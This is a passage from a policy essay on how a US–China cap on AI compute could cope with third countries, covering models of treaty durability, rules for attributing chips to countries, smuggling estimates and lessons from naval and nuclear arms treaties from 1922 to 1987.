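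The loss can be large. Suppose the 6 points of safety benefit and the 2 points of cost build up evenly over a ten-year cap, and an outsider passes the American limit after 46 months. If the parties then abandon the cap, each has gained about 1.5 points instead of the 4 it expected. If they can't rebuild quickly, and so still bear the full cost, each has gained only 0.3 points. With a six-month doubling time, each would lose about 0.9 points in this second case.

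This may be too pessimistic for two reasons. Safety research continues during the delay, so a level of AI that was dangerous when the parties signed may be manageable 46 months later. The outsider may also choose to stop. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a developer that is behind moves at full speed, since it adds no danger until it catches up, and then both hold back if they are not too far above the safety threshold. But when the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both possible equilibria, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

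Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If rivals see a developer's progress only after a lag, the developer can build a lead before they respond. For example, if safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a six-month lag allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate risk, restraint survives only if the lag is short enough. A bilateral cap gives inspectors no right to enter data centres in countries outside it, so the lag could well be longest for those countries.

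The formula applies to caps on national stocks. A strict limit on training runs gives much less time before outsiders can exceed it. MIRI's draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations. About 290 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, and those chips would cost around $9 million at the 2025 prices in the draft. Many countries could exceed such a limit immediately, which is a strong reason to apply it everywhere.

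The MIRI draft estimates that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would be undone by the next closest actor, "likely in a couple of years". An outsider that starts with a quarter of the capped stock and doubles its compute every year would match that stock in two years. The draft's estimate lies between the 19 and 46 months in the table, but this is weak confirmation, because the estimate concerns AI capability and the table counts only compute.

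### What a two-country model implies

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time a country has to respond when its rival catches up. In the model, two countries agree to pause work on more capable AI, and one is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

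MIRI, by contrast, estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If Gan's mechanism also applied to a third country that was two years behind and relied on others' advances for about 80 per cent of its progress, that country would need roughly four years to catch up with a halted frontier. It would need two years if it relied entirely on its own research and progressed at a constant speed.

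Gan then asks whether a mutual pause can last. Either country might secretly resume work, and monitoring must detect the secret programme before it catches up. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, such a programme would progress faster the later it started. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although the capability gap stays the same.

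A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the dates.

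Gan's catch-up time shrinks because the pause limits research but lets stocks of chips grow. A cap that froze both countries' stocks would stop it shrinking between them, but not for an outsider whose stock was still growing. Catch-up time also depends on the compute ratio. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A cap that moved gradually from a 3-to-1 ratio towards parity might therefore need stricter inspections each year.

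Adding a third country would change the model's structure as well as its numbers. The country would need its own path of progress, including what it learns from whichever country is ahead. With three countries that can each pause or advance, there are eight possible outcomes instead of four, and each outcome needs a payoff for every country and a risk of catastrophe. The monitoring would need the most rethinking. In Gan's model, the two countries agree to inspections and pay for them, and each responds if it finds the other cheating. An outsider has made no such agreement and can build openly, so the model would have to specify who watches it, who pays, and whether the United States and China respond together or one resumes development while the other waits.

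It is even uncertain whether an uncapped third country would shorten or lengthen the agreement. In Gan's example, each country has half the control over the future if both race, and a successful secret advance wins all of it. A third country holding a fifth would leave 40 per cent for each of the other two. If a secret advance would still win everything, including the third country's share, cheating becomes more tempting and, under Gan's equations, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. If the third country would keep its fifth regardless, cheating wins less and the agreement lasts about 27 months.

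## How to decide whose compute a chip is

So far, each country has had a stock of compute, such as 70 units for the United States and 15 for China. Real chips are harder to assign to a country, because a chip may stand in one country, belong to a company from another and run the work of a company from a third. The rest of the AI industry is just as spread out. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position on Swiss territory. They link companies headquartered in Vietnam to one position, and find four on Vietnamese territory. They add that neither kind of link shows that a government controls the activity.

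If a rule assigns a chip to a third state, a bilateral cap does not cover it. The rule could assign chips by where they are, who owns them, who uses them or who could cut them off.

### Where the chip stands

A location rule counts the chips inside a country's borders. It is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. Its weakness is that people in other countries can use those chips remotely. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export controls, the researcher Lennart Heim points out that a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely, which is not possible with a missile. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI systems by country, likewise warns that a system's location does not determine who uses it.

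The main data on location come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

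Customs records can be badly wrong about particular routes. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who trusted the Malaysian records would assign about $3.2 billion of servers to the wrong country. The host government may not have better information. Malaysian authorities lack proper records of who buys chips in the country and have asked Washington for the names of importers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

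A party can avoid the limit under a location rule by building abroad. Suppose the limits are again 12 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 4 million for China, and American companies put their next 3 million in third states. The official ratio stays at 3 to 1, but American companies now have 15 million, or 3.75 times China's stock.

Chips can also be stored just outside the territory a treaty covers. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Those chips equal 15 per cent of China's limit in this example. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but a treaty that referred only to the mainland would leave them out. A treaty would also need a rule on whether chips count before they are installed.

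### Who owns it

An ownership rule counts the chips that belong to a country's companies, wherever the chips are. The best data for this rule are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch starts with estimates of total chip sales, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Because many inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs simulations with a range of values and reports the median.

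According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any foreign compute they rent.

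When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch assigns them to the cloud company. By this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. This barely affects the American total, because the cloud companies they rent from are also American. It matters much more when the rental crosses a border. If a Singaporean company owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, an ownership rule counts them for Singapore.

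If a treaty counts chips by owner, a country's companies could get around the cap by selling chips and renting them back. An American company could sell 500,000 chips to a foreign investment fund and lease them back the same day. The American count would fall by 500,000, though the chips would still do the same work for the same users. Ordinary finance already produces similar arrangements. Some of xAI's data centres may have joint owners, such as developers or outside investors, and Epoch AI attributes ownership without strict legal criteria. A treaty would need strict criteria and a way to identify the owners behind shell companies. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) needed Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to map how restricted chips reach China, including the ownership structure behind one importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips.

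### Who uses it

A user rule assigns a chip to the country of the company whose work it runs. This comes closest to what a rival fears, since a Chinese developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. Unfortunately, it also has the least data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five developers, all of them American or owned by American companies:

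| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or around 30 per cent of the world's stock. Epoch bases these figures on power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other products. The data include no figures for Chinese developers and no national totals.

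A treaty would have to define "user". About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running finished models for around a billion people worldwide. If the user were the person prompting the model, many of the chips doing this work would count towards other countries, so it makes more sense to treat the company that runs the model as the user. The company's nationality can also be unclear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is in California, so its 1.58 million H100-equivalents could count towards either Britain or the United States.

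The US government faced the same choice in November 2026, when it issued its restrictions on overseas data centres. Chinese companies had been training models on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the rule takes into account where both the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

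The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres networked into a single system count as one.

Chinese companies could rent 70,000 H100s and stay below the threshold by spreading them across 100 unconnected data centres, with 700 in each. These chips would be much less useful than one large cluster for training a frontier model, but they could serve customers or run many smaller experiments. A cap on national totals would close this gap by adding up all the sites, as long as cloud companies identified their real customers and not just resellers.

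The amount of compute a company rents also changes from month to month. A company that rents 60,000 chips for two months and none for the other ten averages 10,000 over the year. An average is fair for a limit on the national stock, but it would hide a large training run. A rule that counts chips by user would therefore need to record peaks as well as averages.

### Who could cut it off

A chip's owner can end a customer's contract, the host state can cut off its electricity or seize it, and the state that controls exports can withhold replacements or prohibit certain uses. Under the November rule, the exporting state claims this last power over covered chips even after export, including when a data centre later takes on Chinese customers. Counting chips by who could cut them off helps in judging how dependable compute would be in a crisis. For instance, compute that a Chinese company rents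 from an American cloud company is less dependable than compute from Huawei chips it owns in China.

But a state that can switch a chip off may not be able to use it. The United States might be able to deprive an Emirati company of 50,000 chips without being able to train anything on them, so it would be odd to add those chips to the American stock. Several states may also be able to stop the same chip, so totals under this rule can exceed the number of chips in the world.

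No dataset measures cut-off power directly. The chip maker's nationality is a rough proxy, since a government has the most leverage over its own suppliers. Epoch's sales data separate Huawei's chips from American ones. A party could manipulate the count by signing away its legal right to interfere while keeping the technical means to do so. This rule is more useful for deciding how much weight to give compute a party has already counted than for deciding which party counts it.

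### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to about 11 per cent. Both figures come from the same Epoch data on who owns the compute. The lower figure is based on H100-equivalents, and the higher one, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, is based on gigawatts of power.

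Chinese hardware uses more electricity to do the same work. If China has 5 per cent of the compute and 11.5 per cent of the power, its chips use about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as everyone else's. If the two countries agreed to a ratio of 3 to 1 in gigawatts and kept their present kinds of hardware, the United States would have about 7.4 times China's compute. H100-equivalents are a better unit than gigawatts for setting the ratio, although they rely on rated speeds, which Epoch cautions may not reflect how Huawei's chips perform in practice.

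Smuggling raises China's share under any unit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate of chips that left the legal supply chain with an estimate of chips on sale in China's grey market. For example, it cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The number of missing chips that reached China is uncertain.

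The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent. China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and its own production, out of a world stock of about 22 million. Adding the central estimate for smuggling raises China's share from just over 5 per cent to between 8 and 9 per cent, with an uncertainty interval of about 7 to 13 per cent.

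The 10 per cent figure from the imports data measures compute that has ended up in China, whoever owns it. It probably includes some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs recorded servers that Malaysian customs did not. Its closeness to the 11 per cent measured by power is a coincidence. Analysts can also count individual clusters, as Epoch does in a separate dataset, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats that dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that Epoch could verify.

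The table gives percentages of the world's AI compute. A dash marks a gap.

| | By location | By ownership |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | at least 74 |
| China | about 10 | just over 5, or 8–9 with smuggled chips |
| Europe | about 5 (estimate, measured in power) | – |
| Gulf states | – | – |
| Rest of the world | – | – |

The American ownership figure combines the five large companies' 71 per cent with about 3 per cent for xAI, and leaves out smaller American owners. As a rough estimate, subtraction leaves about 13 per cent by location for the Gulf states and the rest of the world, and at most 21 per cent by ownership for Europe, the Gulf, everyone else and those smaller American owners. The columns cover different periods, so the two-point difference between the American figures does not show how much compute American companies own abroad. Europe 2031 also projects shares for 2031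 of 15 per cent for China, 5 for Europe, 11 for the rest of the world and just under 70 for the United States.

On these figures, the United States has about 7 times as much compute as China by location and almost 15 times as much by ownership, or about 9 times if smuggled chips count. A cap that froze American compute and set the ratio at 3 to 1 would let China multiply its counted stock by 2.4 under a location rule and by almost 5 under an ownership rule. The earlier result on relative gains hardly changes. With 72 per cent of compute in the United States and 10 per cent in China, China's weight on the American gain is 0.80, compared with 0.82 under the illustrative shares.

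These shares will soon be out of date, so the parties would need a new count on the day they signed. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

### One data centre under every rule

Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi. It uses half of them itself and rents the other half to an Emirati company.

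| Attribution rule | United States | United Arab Emirates | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Who could cut it off | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

A location rule would let the American company put as many chips in Abu Dhabi as it liked without using any of the American allowance, while an ownership rule would count each chip against that allowance. The last row adds up to 200,000 because the American company can end the rental and the Emirati government can shut down the site.

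If the Emirati company then sublets 20,000 chips to a Chinese developer, only the user row changes, to 50,000 for the United States, 30,000 for the Emirates and 20,000 for China. The sublease would not change any country's total under a treaty that counted chips only by location or ownership.

The parties could close most of these gaps by counting a chip towards a country if it meets any of the first three tests. All 100,000 chips would then count towards the United States, which could reduce its count only if it moved them out, sold them and stopped using them. The drawback is that the 20,000 sublet chips would count twice, towards the United States as owner and China as user. The parties could accept this as a stricter limit, or give the user priority whenever both have a claim. Either way, they would need customer records from cloud companies in third states, which have no duty under a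 bilateral cap to provide them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has tried to limit compute country by country before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Part of the concern was that AI companies build where power is cheap and obstacles are few. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, notes that such places may not share American priorities and may be hard to insulate from Beijing. The rule put every country in one of three tiers:

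- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. They faced almost no limits on imports.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Poland and the Gulf states. Each country could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington.
- **Tier 3** was countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, which could expect Washington to refuse licences.

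Trusted companies from Tier 1 could build in Tier 2 countries without their chips counting toward those countries' limits, as long as they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI compute in Tier 1 and put no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. An American company with a million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in Tier 1 as a whole, and could have put up to 70,000 in the Emirates.

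The rule therefore combined location with ownership. In the Abu Dhabi example, a trusted American company could have had its 100,000 chips there only if it owned at least 1.43 million worldwide, but none of them would have counted against the Emirati limit. An Emirati company would have needed a special authorisation to buy the same chips, because they amounted to twice that limit. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, with Germany in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2, and gave India the same basic limit as Malta.

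The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, so no one found out whether the system could work. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster attributes part of the pressure to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The department formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. The episode is better evidence about the politics of such limits than about whether the counting would work. Limits on friendly countries proved too unpopular to keep even though Washington could set them alone, and a treaty would also need Beijing's agreement.

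### The objection that compute does not suit arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, think a better attribution rule would not help. They call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI, which they see as a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapon. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. What countries really compete over, in their view, is hours of chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which they think inspections or ceilings can control. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the part of the paper that makes this argument.)

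This is a good argument against limiting particular uses of AI. A cap on the national stock is different, because inspectors could count a chip without knowing what it was doing. The chip's many uses do make the cap a bigger sacrifice, since a country gives up medical research and business software along with military applications.

A count of chips is an imperfect measure of power. Dodge and Hochberg cite R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and reportedly trained for under $6 million. Better methods can get more from the same chips, so a fixed cap on compute could slow AI progress in either country but would not stop it.

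Their own policy also depends on tracking compute. They describe hardware as the most visible of the inputs and want strict controls on it, including on cloud access and chips already in circulation. Enforcing those controls would require knowing where chips are and who uses them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among US policymakers in ways to verify a chip's location. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of some large sites. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

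Cheating is the more serious problem. Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to obey a treaty and China to evade it, and they cite smuggling and remote access as signs that enforcement is already weak. Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 smuggled chips made up about a third of China's stock. If China hid that many on top of a declared limit of 4 million, a declared US–China ratio of 3 to 1 would actually be about 2.6 to 1. The parties could compensate by setting China's declared limit at 3.34 million, but Beijing would have to accept a penalty for cheating that it might not be doing.

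Errors also do more harm under a treaty than under export controls. If export controls miss some chips, they still slow China down and take no compute away from the United States. Under a cap, the United States would give up compute in return for Chinese restraint, and each hidden chip would reduce that restraint.

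## How earlier arms treaties counted allies and outsiders

Negotiators limiting battleships, missiles and tanks also had to decide whose weapons to count. Colonies, allies and countries that had not signed could all undermine a limit, and six agreements between 1922 and 1990 dealt with them in different ways.

### The Washington Treaty and the British Empire, 1922

After the First World War, the five leading naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. Each power received a quota. The treaty text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these totals:

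| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The treaty counted the British Empire as one power. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India each had a signature on it, but they shared Britain's quota. This was bloc accounting with an availability weight of 1, since any battleship Australia bought would have counted in full against that quota. In 1924 the Australian navy scuttled its only capital ship, the battlecruiser *Australia*, off Sydney to keep the empire within its limit.

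The treaty counted Britain and the United States separately. Japan had 60 per cent as much tonnage as either of them, but only 30 per cent as much as both combined. A separate article made this easier for Tokyo to accept by barring new fortifications and naval bases on many of the three powers' Pacific islands and in British-held Hong Kong. Without better bases, less of the American and British fleets could operate near Japan. If only half of each fleet could have reached Japanese waters, for example, Japan would have had 60 per cent of their combined usable strength. The freeze on bases thus worked like a lower availability weight, although the treaty did not specify a numerical weight.

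States outside the treaty had no quotas, but the five powers restricted what their own shipyards could build for those states. A warship that a party built for an outsider had to obey the treaty's limits on size and guns, and the party had to tell the others when it signed the contract and when it laid the keel. No party could sell or give one of its own warships to a foreign navy. A party at war also could not take over a warship it was building for another state, as Britain had done in 1914 with two battleships meant for the Ottoman Empire. Without that rule, a party could have kept extra warships in its yards as foreign orders.

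A party could call a conference if a change in circumstances threatened its security, but any amendment needed the others' agreement. Yet any one party could end the treaty for all of them, after a minimum term, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State*, Straus, the American ambassador, reported that French ministers had told parliamentary committees that Japan's exit would leave France free to build warships as it chose.

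### The escalator clause of 1930

The Washington quotas did not cover cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the powers soon competed in cruisers instead. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped total tonnage for all three types, but only for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. The category limits in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* add up to 526,200 tons for the United States, 541,700 for the Commonwealth and 367,050 for Japan.

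France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of these totals. Italy wanted parity with France. France had two coasts and an overseas empire to defend, so it refused unless Britain would guarantee its security. Both accepted other parts of the treaty, such as a size limit for submarines and rules on attacking merchant ships. Under the treaty, a later agreement would set the date and terms on which they might join the main limits.

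Britain had promised to limit its cruisers while two naval powers close to its sea routes had not. The negotiators' solution was an escalator clause, Article 21, which worked as follows:

1. A party decides that new construction by a country outside the limits has materially affected its national security.
2. It tells the other parties how much it will add, in which categories, and why.
3. It may then build the extra ships. It does not need permission.
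4. The other parties may make a proportionate increase in the same categories.
5. All the parties consult about the new situation.

Suppose France had built 20,000 tons of light cruisers and Britain had responded with the same amount. That would have raised the Commonwealth's light-cruiser limit of 192,200 tons by 10.4 per cent. The United States and Japan could then have raised their own limits by the same percentage, adding 14,900 and 10,500 tons. France's 20,000 tons could therefore have led to about 45,400 tons of new construction under the treaty, more than half of it by the United States and Japan, which had much less reason to worry about France.

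Proportional increases preserved the compromise among the three parties, which was probably necessary to get their signatures, but they also meant that one party's local problem could raise the limits for all three. The clause set no figure for how much an outsider had to build before a party could invoke it, so each government could do so whenever it was worried enough.

The signatories rarely used the clause. Britain invoked it in 1936, months before the treaty expired, to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

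### Escalators in the 1936 treaty

Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936. Two months later, the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which dropped the limits on national totals and mainly limited the size and guns of individual ships. The treaty dealt with outsiders in two ways.

The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches on the condition that the other Washington powers agreed to this, according to the text in the National Library of New Zealand's parliamentary papers. Japan did not agree by the deadline in April 1937, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The parties knew in advance what would happen and when, and they did not have to judge how threatening Japan was.

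The treaty had no such formula for automatically raising the limit on ship size, and the increase required complicated diplomacy, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. After Japan refused to say what it was building, the three governments raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in June 1938. Japan had by then been building the *Yamato* for seven months. It would displace more than 60,000 tons, far more than the new limit allowed the three governments to build.

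The gun clause depended only on whether Japan had signed, which no one could hide. A clause that depends on how much an outsider has built is harder to apply because the parties must first find out that amount, and a compute escalator would have the same difficulty.

### A ratio that ignored everyone else, 1935

In an exchange of letters in June 1935, Britain and Germany agreed that the German fleet would never exceed 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Under the terms in NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Germany would keep to the ratio "in all circumstances", whatever other powers built. If others upset the balance with "abnormal and exceptional construction", Germany could ask Britain to review the situation, but the ratio would stand unless both governments agreed to change it.

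This is almost the reverse of the 1930 escalator, under which a party could decide for itself to start building. The exception was submarines, where Germany promised to stay at 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's tonnage but could go up to parity if it judged this necessary, after giving notice and holding a friendly discussion.

The First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, defended the agreement in the House of Commons three days after the signing. He said that Germany was already building a fleet beyond what the Treaty of Versailles allowed, and that Britain had limited the consequences (Hansard, 1935). He also thought the fixed ratio would help other naval powers, since their shipbuilding would no longer give Germany a reason to build more.

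Britain's deal with Germany looked worse to France, because it gave Germany the right to a slightly larger battle fleet than France could have. Versailles had allowed Germany no submarines and no ship larger than a 10,000-ton cruiser, as RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015) explains. Germany now accepted the 35 per cent ratio in principle for each type of ship. For capital ships, 35 per cent of Britain's Washington quota is 183,750 tons, and France's quota was 175,000 tons.

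France also had no control over how large the German fleet could become, because the German limit depended on the British total. If Britain had added 100,000 tons to deal with Japan, Germany could have added 35,000, and France would have had to face those ships in European waters. A US–China compute ratio without fixed totals would put some third states in a similar position. If the United States expanded its stock for reasons unrelated to China, China's limit would rise too, which might worry India much more than the United States.

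Britain gave France an outline of the agreement but did little to accommodate its objections. Hansard (1935) records that the French government handed its written comments to the British ambassador in Paris on 17 June, the day before the signing. When an MP asked why ministers had not taken time to consider them, Anthony Eden replied that Britain had given France the outline. Even The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935), which welcomed the agreement wholeheartedly, described French hesitations as understandable.

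Germany renounced the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in April 1939, less than a month after Britain had promised to defend Poland. Germany argued in the *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (WW2DB) that its offer had always depended on a friendly British policy. Britain replied in the *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (WW2DB) that the two governments had expressly called the agreement permanent. Both sides had promised to ignore what third countries built, but a quarrel about a third country still ended the agreement. The drafting deserves little of the blame, because Hitler's government was preparing for war and would probably have broken any naval limit that got in its way.

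### SALT I and the allies' submarines, 1972

The first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons, SALT I, froze both sides' missile launchers for five years. Its protocol allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950 (FAS, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). Each side could reach its limits only by retiring older launchers. The United States started with 41 submarines and 656 launchers, according to Aerospace Corporation (2021).

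Britain and France, both NATO members, also had missile submarines. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov read out a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union would accept the United States and its allies together having up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers. That left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had or were building, Semenov said, the Soviet Union would have the right to a corresponding increase.

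His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, replied that the United States did not accept these considerations as valid. Semenov repeated his statement on 26 May, the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again.

The table shows how much the allies affected the comparison if both sides built up to their ceilings:

| | Soviet submarines per Western submarine | Soviet launchers per Western launcher |
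|---|---|---|
| United States only | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| United States, Britain and France | 1.17 | 1.11 |

Counting the allies' launchers would have removed about two thirds of the Soviet lead. Semenov said that the agreement partly compensated for an imbalance in submarine deployments, including American bases abroad. The Soviet government could therefore treat its higher ceiling as partial compensation, while the US government could say that it had conceded nothing about its allies. Negotiators on a compute cap could similarly give China a higher limit without mentioning allied compute.

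The statement was also hard to apply. Moscow said it accepted a Western total of 50 submarines, but it tied its claim to extra Soviet submarines only to growth in the allied fleets. If the United States had built up to its own ceiling of 44, the Western total would have reached 53 without any allied growth. Neither government had to settle the question, because Britain and France stayed within their nine submarines while the agreement was in force. If France had added several more, each superpower could have cited a written record to support its view of whether the Soviet response broke the agreement.

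### The INF Treaty, 1987

The dispute returned in the 1980s in talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which led to a ban on all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had deployed a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach most of Western Europe. In response, NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in five European countries while negotiating limits on both sides.

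*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Soviet Union considered British and French nuclear weapons to be available to NATO and ultimately under American control. The United States replied that Britain and France controlled their own weapons and were not taking part in the talks. The Soviet Union proposed limiting each side to 600 medium-range missiles and aircraft, falling to 300 in 1990, with British and French forces counted toward the American total. Counting the allied forces this way would have left no room under the limit for the new American missiles and would also have required the United States to withdraw aircraft.

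The Soviet Union dropped the demand in stages. In October 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev said that the British and French forces were "off the ledger". But the Soviet offer at the time was to keep 729 warheads in Europe while the United States had 100 to 120 single-warhead missiles, and only temporarily. The gap was so large that Moscow may still have been seeking compensation for the British and French forces without saying so. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, an account by State Department historians, also describes continuing Soviet concern about British and French weapons after talks resumed in 1985.

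In his account on ADST, an oral history site for diplomats, the American negotiator Maynard Glitman says the decisive change came in August 1986, when a Soviet general in Moscow asked him whether he would accept 100 missiles in Europe. Glitman asked whether this meant only US and Soviet missiles, with no effect on the British or French ones, and the general said yes.

Bohlen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the retreat. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West so that he could reform the Soviet economy. NATO had gone ahead with its deployments despite huge protests, and Soviet leaders preferred giving up their own missiles to facing the American ones, especially the Pershing II, which they thought could reach Moscow. The Soviet Union also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons that the treaty did not cover, and if these could deter the United States, they could also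 deter Britain and France.

This last reason matters most for compute. Moscow could safely ignore the allies' weapons because the treaty covered only part of its arsenal. A cap on training runs might leave China with a similar reserve, since it could still expand its total stock of chips. Under a cap on the national stock, China would have no such reserve, and so would have more reason to insist on counting allied compute than the Soviet Union had in 1987.

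#### West Germany's missiles

One allied force, West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, did become part of the bargain. The United States controlled their nuclear warheads. According to the US Department of Defense, the Soviet Union proposed including these warheads in the spring of 1987, and the United States replied that a bilateral treaty could not involve third-country systems or affect existing cooperation with allies.

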